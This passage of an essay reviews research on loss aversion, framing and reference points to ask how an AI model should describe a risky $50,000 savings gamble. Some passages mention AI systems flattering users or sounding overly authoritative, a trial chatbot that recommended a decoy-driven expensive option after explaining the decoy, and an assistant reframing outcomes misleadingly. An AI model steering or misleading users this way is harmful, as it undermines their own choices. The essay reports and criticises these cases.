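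People may also be cautious about some things and not others. In the German research, people's willingness to take risks in different areas, such as health, driving and careers, correlated at about 0.5. An assistant can therefore infer only a little about how someone would invest from how they book flights.

For these reasons, the researchers leaned towards the off-the-shelf model. They proposed asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, sorting them into five broad groups, and then adjusting the agent separately for each area of life. For an international flight, an agent might plan to arrive six hours early for someone who answered 0 or 1, three hours early for someone who answered 4 to 6, and one hour early for someone who answered 9 or 10. They did not test this system. The rating also wouldn't reveal a user's reference point, because someone who answers 3 might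 compare outcomes with $50,000 or with $52,000.

Later evidence is more favorable to lottery questions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given the 13 choices matched 74% of the person's later choices in similar problems, while an agent given the written instructions matched 71%. An agent given only two choices could do as well as one given the instructions, if the two came from the harder problems or from those designed to expose departures from expected utility theory.

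The weakness seems to be what people write. When the AI wrote a description of each person from the same 13 choices, an agent using that description matched 73% of the person's later choices. But an agent with no information about the person matched 65%, so all of these methods added less than 10 percentage points. The later problems also resembled the earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't show that lottery choices would predict decisions about a mortgage.

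People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% chose the agent that matched them better, which was not significantly more than chance. Users who set a reference point may similarly misjudge their own needs, although Ellis and Huang didn't test this.

The off-the-shelf model has a different weakness, which is that a menu is useful only if its options differ. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the risk attitudes of nine language models, partly to help users choose between them. The models chose between guaranteed amounts and 50-50 gambles in settings such as medicine, investment and education. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always chose the option with the higher average outcome, while Claude Opus 5 was more cautious.

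An agent that chooses by average outcome would accept our user's gamble because the average gain is $500. Mikaelson and colleagues found that such models did not account for the possibility that extra money becomes less valuable as a person gets more. A user who can't afford to fall below a certain amount should therefore give that amount to the agent as a strict limit.

### Showing several frames side by side

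An assistant that doesn't know which comparison matters to the user could show more than one. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, concluded from a review of research that people may use several reference points at once. For the user who is saving for a deposit, the display might look like this:

| Result | Total | Compared with today | Compared with the deposit |
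|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | $50,000 | No change | $2,000 short |
| Accept and win | $53,000 | $3,000 more | $1,000 to spare |
| Accept and lose | $48,000 | $2,000 less | $4,000 short |

Researchers have tested a simpler approach that combines gain and loss wording. *Evaluating framing effects* presented people with the problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, described in terms of survival, mortality or both. The survival and mortality versions reproduced Tversky and Kahneman's original result. The paper argues that choices in the combined version can serve as a baseline because they show what people prefer when no single frame influences them. But the wording of the combined version could also affect choices.

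An assistant can also state both sides of each outcome. In the original problem, "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who won't be, while the description of the risky programme covers both possibilities. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested 18 combinations of complete and incomplete descriptions in problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Depending on what the descriptions left out, the usual framing effect grew, disappeared or reversed. When both options were fully described in both frames, the effect was about half its usual size.

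Earlier studies had found no framing effect when descriptions were complete, and only 97 people in DeKay and Dou's original experiments saw complete descriptions. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the test with 1,697 people who closely matched the American population, and still found the effect among the 477 who saw complete descriptions. An assistant that says "you would keep $48,000 and lose $2,000" may therefore reduce the influence of its wording, but is unlikely to remove it.

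Giving both sides also helps when people evaluate a single thing. People tend to rate something more favourably when they read about its success rate than its failure rate. *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin* (Kreiner and Gamliel, 2015) reported that stating both rates reduced this bias in written messages and also in spoken ones, where listeners can't reread and must rely on memory. A voice assistant that reads out several comparisons would require listeners to remember much more.

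None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, or a table that measured the same money from different reference points. Such a table can quickly become too long. The one above needs nine entries for a single gamble, and one for the series of ten gambles would need 36, because the series has 11 possible results plus the option to decline. A user could also see "$2,000 less" and "$4,000 short" in the same row and think that losing would cost them $6,000. An assistant could reasonably show only the totals and any comparison the user has mentioned, and offer others on request.

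### When the user's choice still changes

Suppose the user declines when looking at the column for today's money and accepts when looking at the column for the deposit. The assistant should point this out and remind them that the totals are the same in both cases. If they had misread the table, that may be enough to resolve the inconsistency.

Otherwise, the assistant should ask what makes the difference. If the user would lose the home without $52,000, the deposit column shows a real consequence and deserves more weight. If nothing practical depends on either figure, the assistant has no neutral way to pick a column, and it shouldn't keep repeating the one that leads to the choice it favours. It can give the user facts that are the same in both columns, such as the average gain of $500 and whether they could still pay the rent with $48,000. It can also look for a smaller version of the gamble,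 or find out whether the offer will still be open next week. If the user asks for a recommendation, the assistant should say which comparison its advice relies on.

An agent with permission to invest should leave the money where it is until the user decides. That favours inaction, and if the offer expires, the user misses an average gain of $500. But accepting could cost them $2,000 that they never clearly agreed to risk.

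## Whether loss aversion is a preference to respect or a mistake to correct

Whether a user is right to pass up an average gain of $500 to avoid a possible $2,000 loss depends on why the loss matters so much to them. Measured from $50,000, the gamble scores −750, which is the average gain of 500 minus a penalty of 1,250 for loss aversion. Declining is the better choice if that penalty reflects something the user really cares about, but if the penalty is a mistake, declining costs them $500 on average.

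This dispute divides the five proposals. An assistant that lists only "$53,000 or $48,000", or merges the loss into a portfolio total, hides something the user would want to know if losses truly matter more to them than equal gains. If losses only seem to matter more, an assistant that writes "you could lose $2,000" pushes the user towards a mistake, and one that always measures from the status quo does so routinely.

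### A weight for gain-loss feelings

Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, worked out what follows from each view instead of choosing between them. They write a person's welfare as

*ordinary value* + π × *gain-loss feeling*,

where ordinary value is what an outcome is worth without any comparison to a reference point. People make their choices as if π were 1. Whoever evaluates those choices sets π to 1 if they consider loss aversion a preference, and to 0 if they consider it a mistake. On the scores above, accepting the gamble changes the user's welfare by −750 if π is 1 and by +500 if π is 0.

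Changing the reference point can affect welfare directly, by changing how people feel about the same choice, or behaviourally, by changing what they choose. For example, Germany presents its Normal Retirement Age as the standard time to stop working, and many workers seem to use it as a reference point, so working longer feels like losing leisure. If the age rises from 65 to 66, someone who works until 67 either way feels the direct effect, because they now feel they have lost one year of leisure instead of two. The behavioural effect applies to someone who retired at 65 only to avoid the feeling of loss. They may now work until 66, which is closer to what they would have chosen without that feeling.

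If loss aversion is a mistake, the feeling of loss doesn't count, so a change in the reference point matters only through its effect on what people choose. If loss aversion is a preference, a small change matters only through its direct effect on how people feel about outcomes, because people who are about to switch are almost indifferent between their options and gain little by switching.

Much applied research assumes simple loss aversion, in which losses hurt but gains bring no extra pleasure. Under this assumption, a lower reference point, which here means expecting fewer years of leisure, makes losses smaller and reduces what people sacrifice to avoid them. Both effects favour the lower reference point, so Reck and Seibold could say it was better without deciding whether loss aversion was a mistake.

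The model was applied to German workers born in 1946, who were roughly 30 times more likely to retire in the month they reached the Normal Retirement Age than the pattern at other ages would suggest. In simulations, raising that age from 65 to 66 delayed retirement by 4.5 months on average. Total welfare, including the pension system's finances, rose by about €7,600 per worker if loss aversion was treated as a mistake and €8,700 if it was treated as a preference. When the reform also cut benefits, as such reforms usually do, the average worker was worse off under either view.

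Reck and Seibold also simulated a larger pension bonus for people who retire late, without changing the reference point. The bonus raised welfare by about €8,200 per worker if loss aversion is a mistake, but lowered it by about €500 if loss aversion is a preference. Similarly, an assistant that persuades a user to gamble while they still measure gains and losses from $50,000 helps them only if their loss aversion is a mistake.

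### Lowering the user's reference point

Reck and Seibold's model contains no risk, and their June 2025 slides list welfare under uncertainty as a question for further work, so applying the model to the $50,000 user is only an illustration. It also requires a version of the model in which gains bring pleasure, because under simple loss aversion, keeping the money would feel the same whether the user's reference point was $50,000 or $48,000. The scores below add the average change in money to the gain-loss feeling, with a lambda of 2.25.

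| Reference point | Feeling about keeping the money | Choice | Welfare if loss aversion is a mistake | Welfare if it is a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52,000 | −4,500 | Gamble | 500 | −3,500 |
| $50,000 | 0 | Keep | 0 | 0 |
| $48,000 | 2,000 | Gamble | 500 | 3,000 |
| $40,000 | 10,000 | Gamble | 500 | 11,000 |

Lowering the reference point from $50,000 to $48,000 raises the felt value of keeping the money from 0 to 2,000, although the user is no richer. It also leads the user to take the gamble, which is worth $500 more on average than keeping the money.

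The user switches at a reference point of $49,600, where both options score 400. If loss aversion is a preference, the switch itself adds nothing at that point, and welfare rises only because the user's feelings improve. If it is a mistake, the switch is worth the full $500.

A reference point of $52,000 also leads the user to gamble. This is an improvement if loss aversion is a mistake, but if it is a preference, the user feels the pain of falling short of $52,000. Only the lower reference points raise welfare under both views.

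### Should an assistant describe everything from the worst outcome?

An assistant that maximised welfare in this model would tell the user, "You're sure of at least $48,000. Declining adds $2,000, and accepting gives you an even chance of adding $5,000 or nothing." It would also describe every other choice relative to its worst outcome. If gains bring pleasure and loss aversion is a preference, it would use an even lower reference point. The gamble scores 51,000 when measured from zero, so the assistant could keep raising the user's welfare, as the model measures it, by reminding them that they might have had nothing.

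Reck and Seibold noticed a similar problem in their own results, which seemed to imply that governments should raise the retirement age as far as possible. They discuss several limits on that conclusion.

People may be loss averse about more than one thing. Suppose a user is choosing between a job that pays $60,000 and one that pays $50,000 but leaves Fridays free. If the assistant uses the lower-paid job as the reference point, the other job offers a gain in pay but a loss of free time. When reference points are tied together like this, the best one is the option the person would choose without gain-loss feelings, so the assistant would need to know which job is better for the user before describing the choice. In the retirement simulations, when people were loss averse about income as well as leisure, the best retirement age was above 68 if loss aversion was treated as a mistake and slightly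 below 66 if it was treated as a preference.

This limit disappears if the assistant can lower each reference point separately, for example by comparing each job with one that pays $50,000 and includes no free Fridays. Reck and Seibold show in their appendix that low reference points for everything are then best again. The limit also doesn't apply to the $50,000 user's gamble, which involves only money.

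Credibility is a more serious limit. Reck and Seibold point out that workers may not believe that 80 is a normal age to retire. A user who can see $50,000 in their account may likewise ignore an assistant that uses $48,000 as the reference point.

A user who accepts the lower starting point may feel bad about it. *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking* (Mellers, Yin and Berman, 2021) reports that people who feel bad about a reference point often give gains more weight than losses. Participants imagined a salary and rated how they would feel if it changed by $10,000. From $60,000, a cut lowered the average rating by 3.88 points and a rise increased it by 1.56. From $20,000, a cut lowered it by 1.49 and a rise increased it by 4.55. A user who measures from a dreaded outcome might therefore accept a gamble that loses money on average. The evidence is mixed, however, because when the researchers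 asked other people directly which change would cause the stronger emotion, most chose the cut at both salaries.

The appendix shows that the lowest reference point, not the status quo, remains the best default under both views even with diminishing sensitivity. If loss aversion is a mistake, an extremely high reference point works equally well, because people so far below it hardly notice a further loss and choose as if they had no gain-loss feelings. But that same reference point is the worst possible if loss aversion is a preference.

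The illustration also assumes that the user still measures from $48,000 when the result arrives. Someone who loses will probably remember having $50,000. Measured from $50,000, gambling scores −250 if loss aversion is a preference, compared with 0 for keeping the money. If the assistant's description affects the decision but not the later feeling, a lower reference point helps the user only if loss aversion is a mistake, so the two views disagree again.

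The approach would be dishonest in any case. "Declining adds $2,000" suggests that the user has $48,000 now, when they have $50,000. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not create false impressions, even with true statements. The model includes money and feelings about gains and losses, but not the harm of being misled. An honest assistant can still mention the worst outcome: "The least you could end up with is $48,000, which is $2,000 less than you have now." But the second half of that sentence brings back the comparison with current wealth that the low reference point was supposed to remove.

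### Do losses hurt as much as people predict?

One argument for treating loss aversion as a mistake is that people may be wrong about how losses will feel. *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) reports two small experiments that tested this. In the first, 54 people either played a card-guessing game or watched a computer play it. Those who watched predicted that losing $4 would affect their happiness more than winning $4. Among those who played, the winners were no happier than the losers.

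In the second, 51 students received $5, then won another $5 or lost $3 on a coin toss. They expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. The losers felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later, while the winners had predicted their feelings accurately. The researchers also asked some of the students what they would think about afterwards. About 42% of the eventual losers expected to think about still being $2 ahead, but 75% did.

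People who lost money in the experiments could easily console themselves by thinking "I still made $2". A user who loses $2,000 of their own savings has no such profit. Kermer and colleagues accepted that large losses might hurt more than equal gains please, but argued that people would still overestimate the pain. An assistant shouldn't conclude from losses of $3 and $4 that the user would soon get over losing $2,000.

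McGraw and colleagues (2010) questioned how such studies measure feelings. In *Comparing Gains and Losses*, they argued that people tend to judge losses against other losses and gains against other gains, so a rating of 4 may not mean the same for both. In their study, people rated winning and losing $200 as about equally intense, but most said the loss would be more intense when they compared the two directly. This weakens Kermer and colleagues' comparison of winners with losers. It has less effect on the finding that losers felt better than they had predicted, because in the coin-toss study the same people rated their predicted and actual feelings on the same scale.

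Mellers, Yin and Berman also objected that many studies assume people start from a neutral mood. In an earlier study by two of them, 151 people rated their current mood at 1.34 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5. They expected to feel 4.26 after winning $200 and −3.54 after losing it. Measured from their actual mood, the loss is a change of 4.88 and the gain a change of 2.92. Measured from zero, the loss looks milder than the gain. Kermer and colleagues had already subtracted each person's starting mood, so this problem doesn't explain their result.

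The most direct challenge comes from *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013), which analysed data on 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in the United Kingdom. Falls in income affected well-being more than equal rises did. Extra money matters less the more a person has, but this didn't explain the difference. However, the income changes weren't random, and a fall in income can come with other troubles, such as illness. The study also doesn't fully contradict Kermer and colleagues, because losses could hurt more than gains please and still hurt less than people expect.

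Other research suggests that the choice and the later feeling may have different causes. A review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) concluded that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss averse they were when choosing. In *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier and colleagues, 2016), people felt losses no more strongly than gains but gave losses more weight when deciding. If so, a user's refusal is weak evidence of how much a loss would upset them. Reck and Seibold nonetheless cite later psychological and brain research as evidence that the pain of losing is real and not just a forecasting error.

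People may also suffer before they know the result. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* suggests that dread could explain part of the gap Kermer and colleagues found, if people include the wait when they predict how bad a loss will be. A coin toss leaves little time for dread, but a user whose investment pays out in a year could worry for months, even if it makes money.

The comparison itself may also change how an outcome feels. In eight studies with 4,999 people, *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast* found that comparisons affected feelings about bad outcomes more than feelings about good ones. This was true of both predicted and experienced feelings. An assistant's choice of reference point might therefore directly affect how much a loss hurts. No study has tested this with an AI assistant or shown that the effect would last until the user learned the outcome.

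### What would settle the dispute

A decisive study would need losses large enough to matter to the people who took them. It would measure each person's loss aversion when they made their choice, then track their dread before the result and their mood for months afterwards, using the same scale for gains and losses. Researchers could follow people who were already making risky investments, since they can't reasonably take $2,000 from volunteers' savings.

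For the $50,000 user, the possible gain and loss balance at a lambda of 1.5. Declining would be right by the user's own feelings if losing a dollar, including the dread, felt more than 1.5 times as bad as gaining one feels good. At a lower ratio, declining would be a mistake, so a finding that losses hurt more than gains please would not be enough to justify every refusal.

Some people object to gambling with their savings however they would feel afterwards, like the cautious client whose adviser made a risky bet that paid off. Even a precise ratio wouldn't settle whether their loss aversion is a preference or a mistake. Better evidence would be whether they still declined the gamble after learning how such losses usually feel and reconsidering.

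## Which descriptions produce choices that people endorse on reflection

A researcher could test whether a user would still decline a gamble after reconsidering by describing it in two ways, pointing out any conflict between the user's answers, and asking whether the conflict makes sense to them. If they say it doesn't and change one answer, the original answer was probably a mistake by their own standards. If they understand both descriptions and keep both answers, the difference between the descriptions may matter to them.

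By this standard, the best default is the description under which people's first choices most often match the ones they make after reconsidering.

### Letting people revise conflicting choices

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried this method with 596 Cornell students, 237 of whom returned for a second session two to four weeks later. The students imagined investing for retirement, and each outcome was an amount they could spend every year from age 65. In one version, they imagined being 35 and chose between a safe $100,000 a year and a risky investment. The risky investment gave them an equal chance of facing either of two further choices at 50. One was between a certain $72,000 and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000, and the other between a certain $150,000 and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000.

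The researchers presented choices from this plan in seven ways. Some screens showed a later choice on its own, some showed the whole plan, and some merged the stages, so that one 50% chance followed by another became a 25% chance. Someone who follows expected utility theory would choose the same way every time. Among students who attended both sessions, initial choices contained 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies.

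Next, the students saw pairs of their own choices side by side, with a question about whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. They could change either choice, both or neither. About half of the pairs were already consistent, and these served as a baseline for how often people change an answer merely because they are asked about it. Students made inconsistent pairs consistent 46.0% of the time, but changed consistent pairs only 1.9% of the time.

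The inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% to 11.0% by the end of the first session, rose to 15.1% at the start of the second, and fell to 8.4% by the end of it. Circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of those possible. Most students faced new amounts of money in the second session, but their inconsistency rate still started well below the original, so they had probably learned something more general than their previous answers.

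In 45.7% of their explanations for revising, students said they had made a mistake, and in 38.4% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues counted both as support for the principle that the choices should match. But the second explanation suggests that reconsidering can create a preference as well as uncover one.

Some students may also have revised their choices to please the researchers, although they gave this reason in only about 1% of their explanations. They read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. Benjamin and colleagues later recommended "and" instead, because "but" hints at an error. An assistant would give the same hint if it wrote "you declined when I mentioned the loss, but accepted when I listed the totals".

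### The inconsistency that did not decline

Two of the principles in the experiment concerned things that might have happened. One was that people should make the same choice whether or not they can see the parts of the plan that chance has already ruled out. Violations of it fell from 12.9% to 3.8%. The other was that a choice at 50 should not depend on whether the person has also had to decide about the safe $100,000 at 35. Violations of it barely changed, from 13.9% to 14.2%. The paper's introduction names the wrong principle as the exception, but its detailed results clearly show that it was the second.

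So the students mostly learned to ignore what they might have got by luck, but some still chose differently after turning down a safe option. Benjamin and colleagues suggested that the rejected amount might have become a reference point. They tested a simple model of this idea, which predicted that people would take more risks after giving up a sure payoff. But about as many choices became more cautious as became riskier, so the model doesn't explain most of the violations.

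An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a user who has just turned down a secure job would stop caring about it if they thought more clearly. But the result doesn't show which way the comparison should affect the user's next choice, and most choices in the experiment did follow the principle.

Every outcome in the experiment was a positive yearly total, and the wording never varied between gains and losses, so the results can't show whether people stand by a refusal that depends on the word "lose". The choices were also hypothetical, and the students, who were 21 on average, had little experience of planning for retirement. Benjamin and colleagues proposed applying the method to loss aversion next.

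Kahneman and Tversky observed informally in a 1984 article that people who had given conflicting answers to the disease problem were often puzzled when they saw the conflict. After rereading both versions, they still wanted to play safe when the problem mentioned lives saved and to gamble when it mentioned lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. If users react this way to "you could lose $2,000" and "you would have $48,000", pointing out the conflict may leave them unable to decide.

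### Choosing between a rule and a choice

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, began by presenting the principles as general rules, which the students in the Cornell experiment never saw. They studied six axioms, or basic rules of rational choice. One of them, independence, implies that someone who prefers $10 to a gamble should also prefer a 50% chance of the $10 to a 50% chance of the gamble.

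Participants could let each rule make a relevant choice for them or make it themselves, with real money at stake. They accepted the axioms about 85% of the time but accepted deliberately unappealing rules that reversed the axioms only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. They then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

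When a choice conflicted with a rule they had accepted, participants could change the choice, drop the rule or leave the conflict unresolved. They changed the choice in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. They left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, which is hard to explain if every conflict came from a slip that people would want to correct.

Other experiments have found less support for the axioms. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse found participants often stuck to choices that broke an axiom and considered them reasonable in context. Benjamin and colleagues describe a similar result from 1974, when Slovic and Tversky gave people an argument against the choice they had just made and few changed their minds. Critics have argued that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method may make the axioms seem more compelling than they are.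 The results may be mixed because people are attracted to a simple rule until they see what it requires, or because they fail to understand the rule.

Even full support for these axioms wouldn't show that loss aversion is a mistake. A user who always measures from $50,000 acts as if each dollar below that amount were worth 2.25 times as much as each dollar above it, which is unusual but can satisfy all six axioms. The user becomes inconsistent only if their reference point moves to $48,000 when the assistant changes its wording. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't test that inconsistency either, because all their prizes were between $0 and $30 and nobody could lose money.

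### Learning from people who choose the same way under both frames

Researchers can also estimate preferences without asking anyone to reconsider. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck proposed treating a choice as informative about a person's preference if the person would make it under either frame.

Suppose a share *a* of people choose the safe option when the wording favours it, and a smaller share *b* choose it when the wording favours the gamble. If the wording never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, *b* is the share who would choose the safe option under both frames, and 1 − *a* is the share who would choose the gamble under both. Among people who choose consistently, the share who prefer the safe option is

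*b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*).

In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 pair of problems, 84% took the sure amount when it was a gain and 31% took it when it was a loss. So 31% would take it in both problems, 16% would gamble in both, and 53% would switch. Among the consistent choosers, 31/47, or about 66%, prefer the sure amount. Among everyone, the share who prefer it could be anywhere from 31% to 84%, depending on what the switchers prefer.

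Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the switchers. The simplest is that they have the same mix of preferences as the consistent choosers, perhaps after adjusting for traits such as age and education. This could easily be wrong, because people who ignore the wording may be better with numbers, and people who are better with numbers may like gambling more or less than others do.

The method also assumes that the wording affects people's choices but not how good the outcomes are for them. If the word "lose" makes a bad result hurt more, a switcher might be right to decline under one description and accept under the other. Reck and Seibold left a similar question open when they calculated welfare both with and without gain-loss feelings.

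The method removes the influence of the assistant's wording, but users can still supply their own reference point. Suppose a user reads "$48,000", subtracts it from the $50,000 they have now, and declines, as they would after reading "you could lose $2,000". The method classifies them as preferring to decline, although they are still measuring from $50,000. Whether declining is best for them still depends on whether their loss aversion is a mistake.

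### Algorithms that aim at reflective equilibrium

In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) proposed that the main goal of AI decision support should be to help people reach the choice they would endorse. They define reflective equilibrium as what a person would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. They treat the difference between that choice and the actual one as the person's error.

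Ludwig and colleagues argue that existing approaches make implausible assumptions about this error. If a government leaves people alone, it assumes the error is close to zero. If it nudges everyone towards saving more, it assumes that everyone errs in the same direction, although someone about to be evicted may need to save less. An algorithm could help each person find their own answer. They offer as a model a savings programme in which workers talked to a financial adviser. Of those workers, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% arranged to do so at their next pay rise and 16% made no change.

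Applied to risk, the proposal would rule out a default designed to make every user bolder or every user more cautious. But a developer would still need to know whether the assistant had brought users closer to reflective equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues suggest a test, which they call imperfect, that gives a small random sample of users additional framings and suggestions. If a user's decision stays the same, it may be the one they would make on reflection.

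A decision can stay the same across descriptions for bad reasons. Someone who refuses every investment out of habit would pass the test, as would someone whom the assistant had convinced with a false claim. A user who considers two options equally good might fail it by switching with every new description, without making a mistake. The test works better if researchers also check that users understand the options and ask how much they care which one they get.

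In a published comment on the proposal, Nagaraj (2025) accepted the goal but objected that a choice can satisfy a person now and disappoint them in ten years. Ludwig and colleagues exclude later information from their definition, so they would not count such regret as evidence of a bad decision. For Nagaraj, this leaves open whether the earlier or the later judgment should count. A user who loses the $2,000 may wish they had declined. That regret could mean they underestimated how much the loss would matter, or only that they were unlucky.

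Nagaraj also warned that AI systems may flatter users or sound so authoritative that people stop thinking for themselves. Their design can direct users' attention to whatever the system treats as important. For example, an assistant that asks "have you considered how you'd feel if you lost?" prompts users to reflect on losing but not on winning. Nagaraj suggested safeguards such as contradictory prompts and dissenting explanations. His other concern was ownership, because people tend to value a decision more and regret it less when they feel they made it themselves.

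Nagaraj's own small test of the proposal illustrates the danger of prompting reflection after only one of the choices. Two simulated buyers chose between a practical car and a luxury one. He designed one buyer to be tempted by the luxury car against its own considered values. A general message about practicality didn't help that buyer, but a reminder to reflect did. The reminder appeared only after a buyer chose the luxury car. That is harmless when the designer knows which choice is the mistake, but an assistant doesn't know this for a real user. If it asked "are you sure?" only after users refused a gamble, it would push them towards gambling.

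### A trial of AI support

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation, tested AI support on 3,793 British and American adults (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). Participants worked through a series of problems designed to produce well-known biases. One group had no AI, and the other three had a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first of these three could choose whether to use it, the second had to send it a message before answering, and the third had to use a version that encouraged reflection without giving answers.

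Requiring participants to use the ordinary chatbot reduced three of the four biases. In one problem, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting, and a better room then became available for free. Without AI, the share who kept the hotel room was 29 percentage points higher if they had paid a non-refundable $300 than if they had paid $30. When participants had to use the chatbot, the gap was 16 points. In another problem, a taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes to the airport but got stuck behind a truck, and the passenger missed a flight. This bad luck increased the share who chose the less reliable route next time by 32 points without AI and 10 points with it. The chatbot also made participants' estimates less sensitive to a random number they had just seen.

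In the fourth problem, adding an obviously inferior magazine subscription had no effect on people without AI, but it made people who had to consult the chatbot more likely to choose the expensive option. The chatbot sometimes explained correctly that the inferior subscription was there to steer people toward the expensive option, and then recommended the expensive option anyway.

BIT didn't ask participants whether they would stand by their answers after seeing the alternatives, so its results don't show that people endorsed their less biased choices. The chatbot version that encouraged reflection didn't significantly reduce the effect of the $300 payment, so the ordinary chatbot may have worked mainly because people followed its advice. When everyone later answered two similar problems without AI, those who had used it showed no less bias than the others. By contrast, the Cornell students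 worked through their own conflicting answers and kept some of their improvement for weeks.

The reflective chatbot did make some participants more consistent across two moral problems. In one, a person could save five lives by diverting a train towards someone; in the other, by pushing someone in front of it. BIT noted that pushing a person may be morally different from diverting a train. If so, giving the same answer to both problems is not necessarily an improvement.

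Dropout also made the groups less comparable. Only 65% of people assigned to the reflective chatbot finished the trial, compared with 94% of those without AI, so those who stayed with the chatbot may have been unusually patient or interested. The trial didn't include gain and loss framing, so it can't show whether AI support would help someone who declines an option because its description uses the word "lose".

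### What if there is no settled preference to find?

All these methods assume that people have a preference that doesn't depend on the description, or would have one if they thought carefully. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) challenges this assumption. It argues that economists often picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a person who makes psychological errors, and try to work out what that agent wants. But correct reasoning alone doesn't guarantee the same preferences in every context. Someone with perfect information and self-control might still want a cake more when it is at the front of the counter.

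The user might fully understand the gamble and still want it when they think about $53,000 but not when they think about losing $2,000. If neither reaction rests on a false belief or faulty reasoning, there may be no error for reflection to correct. They could still settle on one answer after reflecting, but it might depend on what they thought about last.

One reply is that a preference can be useful even if it didn't already exist in the person's mind. Benjamin and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who describes such preferences as an account of what matters most to a person that the person can accept or dispute. An assistant might say, "You seem to mind losing savings more than missing out on a gain. Is that right?" The user could correct it. This makes the question more practical, but the user's agreement could still depend on how the assistant worded its account.

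Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) discusses a different defence from the economist Douglas Bernheim, who distinguishes judgments about what we ultimately care about from judgments about how to get it. In his example, a woman who prefers apples picks a box that turns out to contain a pear. Her mistake about the box is no reason to doubt that she prefers apples. If the user declines the risky option because they wrongly believe that losing $2,000 would leave them unable to pay the rent, an assistant can correct that belief without deciding how much they should dislike losses.

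Sunstein doubts that this defence covers many real choices, because most of them depend on predictions. Even a preference for apples may depend on beliefs about how they will taste or affect one's health. The user's dislike of losing money may partly be a prediction about how bad they will feel, and Kermer and colleagues found that such predictions can be wrong. An assistant can offer evidence about those feelings, but there is little evidence on large losses.

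In the Cornell experiment, reconsidering seems to have moved students' choices slightly towards something stable. This is some evidence that settled preferences exist, because if students had merely been tidying up their answers, their final choices in the two sessions needn't have agreed any better than their first ones. Agreement between sessions was 68.1% for first choices and 72.2% for final ones, compared with about 49% for random answers. Among students who faced the same amounts of money both times, it rose from 72.5% to 77.7%, but more than a fifth of their final choices still differed between sessions held a few weeks apart.

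Reflection may not settle some decisions. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) discusses hard choices, in which neither option is better but the two aren't exactly equal. He argues that AI can't discover the right answer when a person's values don't already determine one, but it can help the person commit to an option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. In these cases, an assistant should tell the user that either choice is reasonable, and not claim to have found what they really want.

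### How the five proposals compare

None of these studies compared the five defaults, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

The portfolio view has the clearest support where making choices separately leaves a person worse off whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman combined the options in their 1981 example, everyone chose the pair that was $10 better. It is hard to imagine anyone preferring $10 less on reflection.

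Support is weaker when the combined result is only more attractive on average, as with ten copies of the user's gamble. The Cornell students mostly came to agree that a two-stage risk and its merged version deserved the same choice, and violations fell from 26.1% to 8.9%. But they didn't consistently prefer the answer they had given to the merged version. Benjamin and colleagues reported which way students revised:

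| Which answer was riskier | Revised to match the two-stage answer | Revised to match the merged answer |
|---|---|---|
| The two-stage answer | 33.2% | 16.0% |
| The merged answer | 20.2% | 25.4% |

When they reconsidered, students tended to move towards the riskier answer, whichever description had produced it. The researchers also looked for a description whose first answers already matched the reconsidered ones. Only the two-stage version seemed to qualify, and they considered the data too noisy to be confident about it. The experiment also merged two stages of one risk, whereas a portfolio view combines several risks.

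The students saw only yearly totals and resolved most of their inconsistencies, which gives some indirect support to final-state descriptions. But their choices were inconsistent at first even though nothing on the screen mentioned a loss, so listing totals may remove one source of conflict and leave others, such as the number of stages shown.

Whether people would endorse choices made from a status-quo reference point depends on whether they stand by their loss aversion on reflection, which neither the Cornell experiment nor Nielsen and Rehbeck's tested. Kahneman and Tversky's puzzled respondents suggest that gain and loss wording can still sway people after they reflect, but both wordings swayed those respondents, so their responses don't favour either one.

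The students who kept responding to the safe option they had turned down provide slight support for expectation-based reference points, because comparison with a rejected option can evidently survive reconsideration. But the students responded in different directions, and a rejected option isn't the same as an outcome the person had expected.

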